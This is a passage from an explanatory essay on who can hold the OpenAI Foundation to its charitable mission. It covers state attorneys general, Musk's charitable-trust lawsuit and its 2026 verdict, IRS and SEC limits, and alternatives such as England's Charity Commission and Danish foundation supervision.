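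Elections probably do most to make attorneys general act against a spectacular failure. They do much less to make an official check whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer, because that wins no votes. Elections may also soon have less influence in California, because state law limits attorneys general to two terms. Bonta cannot run for the office again, although he could run for another one. His three elected predecessors all went on to higher office. Jerry Brown became governor again, Kamala Harris became a senator and then vice-president, and Xavier Becerra won the governorship on the same night that Bonta was re-elected, according to CBS News' *Becerra elected California governor* (2026).

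Ambition can also encourage an attorney general to be tough on a company. Suing an unpopular AI developer may be good politics, even in a state with no authority over its charity. Bonta filed his own lawsuit 13 days after the election, too late to win votes in it, which is slight evidence that he wasn't trying to impress voters. But he had announced his subpoena in September, during the campaign.

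The second reply, that the two states monitor each other, has some force. If one attorney general lost interest, the other could still go to court, and OpenAI would have to satisfy both. A state also has no reason to repeat a local demand that brings it no benefit. Delaware's conditions, for example, omit the promise about California headquarters.

But a second state can turn supervision into a contest over money. In 2002 the hospital company HCA won the bidding for Health Midwest, a nonprofit hospital system on both sides of the Missouri-Kansas border, with an offer of $1.125 billion. The attorneys general of both states sued to remove Health Midwest's board, accusing it of abandoning the nonprofit's charitable purpose. They settled in spring 2003, on terms that sent the proceeds to two new foundations, one in each state. According to Brody, no politician had really wanted to stop the sale.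 The two foundations expected to receive about $520 million after expenses, down from early estimates of $700 million to $800 million.

Nobody fought over OpenAI's money in that way, and the two attorneys general seem to have cooperated closely. But two states correct each other only when their interests differ. In the last row of the table, California would gain from a decision that probably harms the mission, and Delaware would have no financial reason to object. Stopping the decision would depend on Jennings or her successor caring about the mission for its own sake.

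### Does stronger oversight change what charities do?

This matters partly because state supervision appears to affect how charities behave. In the best-known attempt to measure that effect, *Constraining Managers without Owners* (2015), the economist Mihir Desai and the accounting scholar Robert Yetman scored each state on the rules its nonprofits face, then compared the scores with what the nonprofits did. In states with stronger provisions for detecting and punishing misconduct, charities spent significantly more on their charitable work, foundations paid out more, and managers earned less.

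In a 2005 version of the study, stricter limits on distributing a charity's money to insiders were associated with higher charitable spending and larger foundation payouts, while stricter reporting requirements were associated with lower pay for insiders. Desai and Yetman also found that nonprofits in states with stronger rules responded to economic downturns with more activity and spread their resources more evenly over time, roughly as a donor would hope.

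These are correlations across states, so they can't prove that the rules caused the difference. States with strict charity laws may also have older charities, a more watchful press or richer donors. Statistical significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the effect may still be small. The scores also measure a state's rules, not whether it has anyone to enforce them.

Some evidence suggests that staff matter as well as rules. The Urban Institute went back to its survey and found that offices with more staff did a wider range of outreach and enforcement. But its paper *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* says only that resources "might be an important correlate" of enforcement, because the survey had not asked how many cases each office brought, so an office that sued once in ten years would have looked as active as one that sued every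 month.

OpenAI's case does not fit the pattern well. Delaware has far fewer rules for charities than California and would presumably score worse on reporting, yet Jennings obtained almost the same conditions as Bonta. She had leverage because a court could stop the deal and OpenAI needed it to close. An attorney general can do a lot with few rules and a small staff when a charity wants something from the state, but rules and staff probably matter more in years when it doesn't.

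The study's measures are also hard to apply to the Foundation. The charities in the study mostly existed to spend money on good works, so more spending was a reasonable sign of better management. By that standard, the Foundation is performing poorly, because the $1 billion in grants it approved over eight months in 2026 is about 0.6% of its $167 billion. An attorney general could press it to give away much more, but it would probably have to sell OpenAI shares to do so. Each sale would reduce the votes that protect its chosen directors from removal, and the extra grants would not show whether those directors had been careful about safety.

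## Who else can hold the charity to its mission?

If both attorneys general stopped overseeing OpenAI, few other people could go to court over its mission. Judges will hear such a suit from one of the charity's directors, some donors, a relator suing in the attorney general's name and, rarely, someone with a special interest in the charity's work. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, tried to qualify as a donor, a relator and a person with a special interest. His case reached a jury, which found in May 2026 that he had sued too late.

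### Why courts keep most people out

A rule that let every beneficiary sue would give eight billion people a claim against the OpenAI Foundation. Most would never sue, but a competitor might. The Foundation would have to pay its lawyers out of charitable assets, so even a hopeless suit would use up money meant to benefit the public. Settling would also be hard, since a deal with one plaintiff would not stop another from suing over the same decision.

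These are good reasons to screen plaintiffs, but they don't show that one official should do all the screening. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court let some trustees of an osteopathic college sue over the majority's plan to turn it into a conventional medical school. The court found "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted that passage in the January 2026 ruling that sent Musk's case to trial (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw).

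### Directors, donors and relators

A charity's directors see minutes and contracts that outsiders don't, which makes them the best-informed plaintiffs. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that a director who sues can continue the case even if the board later declines to re-elect them. Otherwise a board could end a lawsuit by waiting for the plaintiff's term to run out.

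At OpenAI, the difficulty is finding a director who would want to sue. The most likely plaintiffs are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors who don't also sit on the company's board. But either would be suing colleagues whose cooperation they will need the next time they are worried about a model.

Donors traditionally had no right to sue unless they had kept some control over the gift. In a 2005 California case, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on terms that moved the money to another medical school if UCLA broke the conditions. When UCLA failed to appoint a suitably qualified professor, the court let the donor sue. The American Law Institute's summary of trust law has since gone further. The 1959 version excluded the person who had created a charitable trust from enforcing it, but the 2012 version lets that person sue. Even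 so, a donor generally must have attached a specific purpose to the gift, and someone who gives $50 on a website has rarely done that.

A relator needs the attorney general's permission to sue, normally pays for the case, and sues under the office's control. This helps when the office has too few lawyers, but not when it doesn't want the case, because it can refuse permission.

### The Hershey alumni

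The Milton Hershey School's alumni association tested how closely connected to a charity an outsider must be to enforce its mission in court. The association's complaints had helped bring about the 2002 settlement in which the trustees accepted reforms. When the attorney general's office and the trustees replaced that settlement with a weaker one in 2003, the association asked a court to restore the original.

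An intermediate appeals court let the case proceed, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ended it in December 2006. The justices accepted that the former pupils cared deeply about the school, but the association itself stood to gain or lose nothing under either settlement. Milton Hershey's deed also gave it no role, including as a "shadow board" of graduates that could challenge the trustees.

It is hard to think of outsiders better qualified than the members, who had grown up at the school, were organised, and were following details that the attorney general's office had neglected, such as the trustees' term limits. The ruling left them dependent on that office even though they were challenging an agreement it had made. If former pupils are too remote from their school, a ChatGPT user or a worried AI researcher would have almost no chance under the same test.

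### Musk's charitable-trust claim

Musk brought 26 claims in federal court in August 2024. Three were derivative claims, which Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed because Musk had no right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. The most important claim for charity law was breach of charitable trust. Musk alleged that he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

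A gift for a charity's general purposes becomes the charity's property, but a gift for a specific purpose can create a trust, and the donor can then ask a court to enforce that purpose. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were too unspecific to create such a trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract had no more control over a nonprofit than a parent has over a grown child's career.

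In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said it was "a toss-up" whether a trust existed and refused to block the restructuring, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. But she offered an early trial and said that the balance of equities would "certainly tip toward plaintiffs" if a trust existed. Two months later, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general were probably the main cause, but the ruling may have contributed, since she had just told OpenAI that the plan might be unlawful.

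Her January 2026 ruling went further in Musk's favour. She held that he could sue both as the creator of the alleged trust and as someone with a special interest in it. OpenAI objected that much of his money had passed through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at financial firms, which legally own a gift once the donor has paid it in. She replied that the funds had paid OpenAI on Musk's advice. Many wealthy Americans give this way, and the opposite ruling would have stopped them from enforcing the terms of their gifts.

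In a footnote to the ruling, Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which lists who can sue over a breach of charitable trust, did not cover a Delaware nonprofit. She reasoned that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, operated there and allegedly broken its duties there. The footnote may matter more to Attorney General Rob Bonta than to Musk, because Bonta's memorandum with OpenAI had left the reach of California's rules unsettled. He can now cite a judge who agreed with him on part of that question, though her view does not bind California's own courts.

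### Who would get the money?

Musk's case was flawed as an attempt to protect a charity. In January 2026 he asked the court to make the OpenAI nonprofit pay him more than $100 billion, which was most of its assets. His expert reached that sum by calculating how much of OpenAI's value came from Musk's donations.

On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request. He now asked the court to send the money to the nonprofit, remove Sam Altman from its board and undo the 2025 recapitalization. OpenAI (2026) called this a "legal ambush". It also pointed out that a claim for money on the nonprofit's behalf was derivative, and that the judge had already dismissed Musk's derivative claims. It added that under section 5223, only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can ask a California court to remove a director.

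OpenAI's complaint about the late change was reasonable, but its argument about standing exposes a gap in the law. Donors who ask for the money for themselves look greedy and may use up the charity's funds, but they may have no right to sue if they ask for it to go back to the charity instead. Musk could perhaps have avoided this problem by asking only for an order enforcing his alleged conditions, roughly what the donor in the UCLA case wanted.

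### What the attorneys general did

Neither attorney general joined Musk's suit. Delaware's Kathy Jennings told the court in December 2024 that she was reviewing the restructuring, but she backed neither side. Musk asked Bonta to make him a relator, and Bonta's office refused in April 2025. According to press reports, the office said it did not see how the suit served the public and noted that Musk had his own interest in OpenAI's assets, which he had tried to buy in February.

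The refusal was sensible, since Bonta would have been lending the state's name to the owner of a competing AI company while he was negotiating with OpenAI himself. It also shows the limits of relator status as a remedy when officials don't act, because most applicants, unlike Musk, can't afford to sue without the state's help.

In April 2026, OpenAI told the court that Musk's proposed injunction would displace the attorneys general's "ongoing supervisory role". It also said the two officials had approved the recapitalization, though Bonta and Jennings had only agreed not to object to it. OpenAI added that the nonprofit remained under their jurisdiction, a statement California could cite if OpenAI ever disputes Bonta's authority.

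### The verdict and what it left open

By the time of the trial, Musk had narrowed his case to two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026). Nine jurors in Oakland heard three weeks of testimony. On 18 May 2026 they took less than two hours to find that Musk had brought both claims too late, so they did not rule on the allegations themselves, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. Microsoft, which Musk had accused of helping OpenAI, won on the same ground.

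The trust claim had a three-year deadline. Because Musk sued on 5 August 2024, he needed to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the breach before August 2021. He said he discovered it only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. OpenAI answered that it had sent him a draft of the terms for its for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and announced the subsidiary in March 2019. Musk had also complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, which made it difficult to defend 2023 as the date of discovery.

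Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", which understates it, because filing deadlines protect people who have spent years and billions of dollars relying on a decision. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said it was a substantive finding that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. But the jury decided when Musk should have sued, and did not have to decide why he waited.

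It also did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI broke one in 2019, or whether the 2025 recapitalization was lawful. Musk's own nonprofit expert had testified before the trial that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not the 2025 one. This put Musk in a weak position, because the events that most concerned his expert were the oldest.

California's attorney general has more time. The ten-year limit in section 12596 of the Government Code would let the office challenge the 2019 transfer of OpenAI's staff and technology until about March 2029. Bonta has promised not to object to the 2025 recapitalization, but that promise doesn't clearly cover the earlier transfer. He would still have to answer OpenAI's evidence that the nonprofit received fair value.

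Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would have a hard time. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. In July she appointed a mediator for the parts of the lawsuit that had not reached final judgment, including Musk's antitrust claims, MLex (2026) reported. The antitrust claims concern competition, so winning them would not establish OpenAI's obligations to its mission.

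The plaintiff lost the case, but it gave the public figures that neither attorney general had published. Gonzalez Rogers's January ruling disclosed that in 2019 the cap on payouts was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive its residual share only after that. Microsoft's first $13 billion of investment carried rights to as much as $92 billion. The largest part, $60 billion, was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, which would double it in about four years. A cap that rises this fast keeps delaying the nonprofit's share. The right to profits above the caps was therefore worth less than it would have been with fixed caps, which helps OpenAI's argument that 26% was a fair exchange.

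### The tax authority and the securities regulator

When Bonta's office refused Musk's application, it said questions about the nonprofit's tax-exempt status were for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), according to OpenAI. The IRS can revoke a charity's exemption if insiders are taking its income or it stops pursuing charitable purposes. Revocation would punish the Foundation for its directors' misconduct and leave the same people in charge.

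A special tax on "excess benefits" is better targeted. If a charity overpaid an insider by $10 million, the insider would owe a $2.5 million tax and have to return the overpayment. An insider who failed to return it could owe another $20 million. But a supplier counts as an insider only if the charity's insiders together hold more than 35% of the supplier's voting power. Nothing suggests that Altman and his colleagues own that much of Cerebras, the chipmaker whose contract OpenAI's critics call self-dealing.

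The IRS examines well under 1% of charities' returns each year and must keep its examinations confidential. It has no particular expertise in judging whether a charity is pursuing its mission well. If a board replaced AI safety with medical research, the charity would still be doing charitable work, so the IRS would have little reason to object.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would check what OpenAI told investors before a public offering. Bracy and her co-author noted that the SEC was proposing lighter disclosure for the most highly valued companies while the EyesOnOpenAI coalition was asking it for fuller disclosure.

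Disclosure would help outsiders, but the SEC's job is to protect investors. To investors, the safety committee's power to stop a release is a risk that share buyers should be warned about. Investors could sue a company that promised careful safety reviews and skipped them if its shares then fell, but a company that openly told them it cared little about safety would not have misled anyone.

A stock market listing might create a more useful plaintiff by making it much cheaper to qualify for a stockholder suit under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, the required 2% stake cost about $17 billion. After a listing, $2 million of shares would be enough, so 50 of the coalition's member groups could qualify together by buying $40,000 each. The legal test would still be lenient toward the company's directors, since a court will uphold an informed and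 disinterested decision unless no sensible person could have made it. The groups also could not use this right to sue the Foundation's directors.

### What could replace or supplement the present system?

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the Foundation's board votes to exchange its Class N stock for a larger financial stake in OpenAI Group. Each alternative would give different people a chance to stop the exchange.

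| Arrangement | What could happen to the exchange | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Present agreements | A state gets 21 days' notice and has to seek an injunction | Everything depends on two offices acting quickly |
| A ban like the original AB 501 | It might be illegal, depending on the definition of a conversion | Blocks good deals as well as bad ones |
| A review board created by ballot measure | The board could examine it, perhaps after it closed | Investors could not rely on a completed deal |
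| Wider private standing | Donors or watchdog groups could seek an injunction | Legal fees and tactical lawsuits |
| A charity commission | The regulator could freeze it during an inquiry | A new agency, and its mistakes |
| Danish-style supervision | The board would need consent first | Delay, and more power for officials |

In early 2025, Diane Papan, a member of California's Assembly, proposed a bill, AB 501, that would have banned nonprofit AI developers from becoming for-profit businesses. With that ban, an attorney general would not have needed to notice a bad deal, work out its value and be willing to sue. In April 2025, Papan dropped the ban by replacing the bill's text with provisions about aircraft liens.

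Even if the bill had passed, its wording would have been hard to apply to OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta a month later that the recapitalization was "not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind". A court might have agreed, since the nonprofit still exists. A definition broad enough to cover the recapitalization could also have covered the 2019 subsidiary, or a charity selling a failing business for a good price.

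In late 2025, critics filed California ballot measures aimed at OpenAI's restructuring. One proposed a state board that could review and reverse such changes by research charities. The board would help when elected officials are too cautious or too friendly with a company. It would also make completed deals less secure, and OpenAI would surely have challenged a reversal in court. California's constitution bars ballot measures from giving a named private corporation a power or duty, so the drafters had to write general rules for a problem that mostly involved one company. Supporters of a new statute also needed 546,651 valid signatures. None of these measures was on the November 2026 ballot.

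Letting more private parties sue would cost the state less, but Musk's lawsuit shows why such suits need a filter. In England, under the Charities Act 2011, people with an interest in a charity need the Charity Commission's permission to sue over how its trustees manage it. If the Commission refuses, they can ask a High Court judge. A similar rule would have let the Hershey alumni ask a judge as well as the attorney general. An American version could require any recovery to go to the charity and let a judge turn away competitors. A watchdog group would then need another way to pay its lawyers, probably by claiming fees from the defendants if it won.

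The Charity Commission for England and Wales has more staff for its workload than state attorneys general do, and it is less exposed to electoral pressure. It has about 500 employees for roughly 170,000 registered charities, or about 340 charities per employee, compared with about 2,700 in the American survey. It can suspend trustees, restrict a charity's transactions and appoint a temporary manager without a court order, although those affected can appeal to a tribunal. Its board members are appointed, so they don't have to campaign for office.

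A specialist agency can still miss obvious abuse. The Charity Commission registered the Cup Trust, which took in £176 million through a tax-avoidance scheme and gave about £55,000 to good causes. In 2013 the UK's National Audit Office concluded that the Commission was not regulating charities effectively. The law also forbids the Commission to run a charity itself, so it would have about as much trouble as an attorney general deciding whether three more months of safety testing were necessary.

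Denmark has the most relevant experience, because charitable foundations control several of its largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk but only about 28% of the shares. The Danish Business Authority supervises these foundations under a dedicated statute. A foundation needs official consent to change its charter, or to make an extraordinary transaction that could stop it from following the charter. A similar rule for OpenAI would require its Foundation to get a regulator's approval before giving up control. Currently, a state that objects has to convince a judge to block the move.

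Denmark's governance code also recommends that a foundation's directors stay off the board of the company it controls, though foundations may depart from this if they explain why. In November 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company, after the foundation fell out with the company's independent directors over how fast to change the board. The foundation used its votes forcefully, as an active owner would, but the dispute was about running a drug company better. Having one person chair both boards also makes it harder to see who is supervising whom.

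The Danish regulator mainly checks that a foundation obeys the law and its charter. It can readily enforce a charter that requires a foundation to keep voting control of a company, but it would struggle to judge whether a foundation's work "benefits all of humanity." Bonta and Jennings could adopt a similar rule without new legislation by asking the Foundation to amend its certificate of incorporation to require it to keep its Class N stock. They would also need a promise that the board would not remove this requirement without their consent. OpenAI would have less reason to agree now than in October 2025, when it needed both officials to let the recapitalization close.
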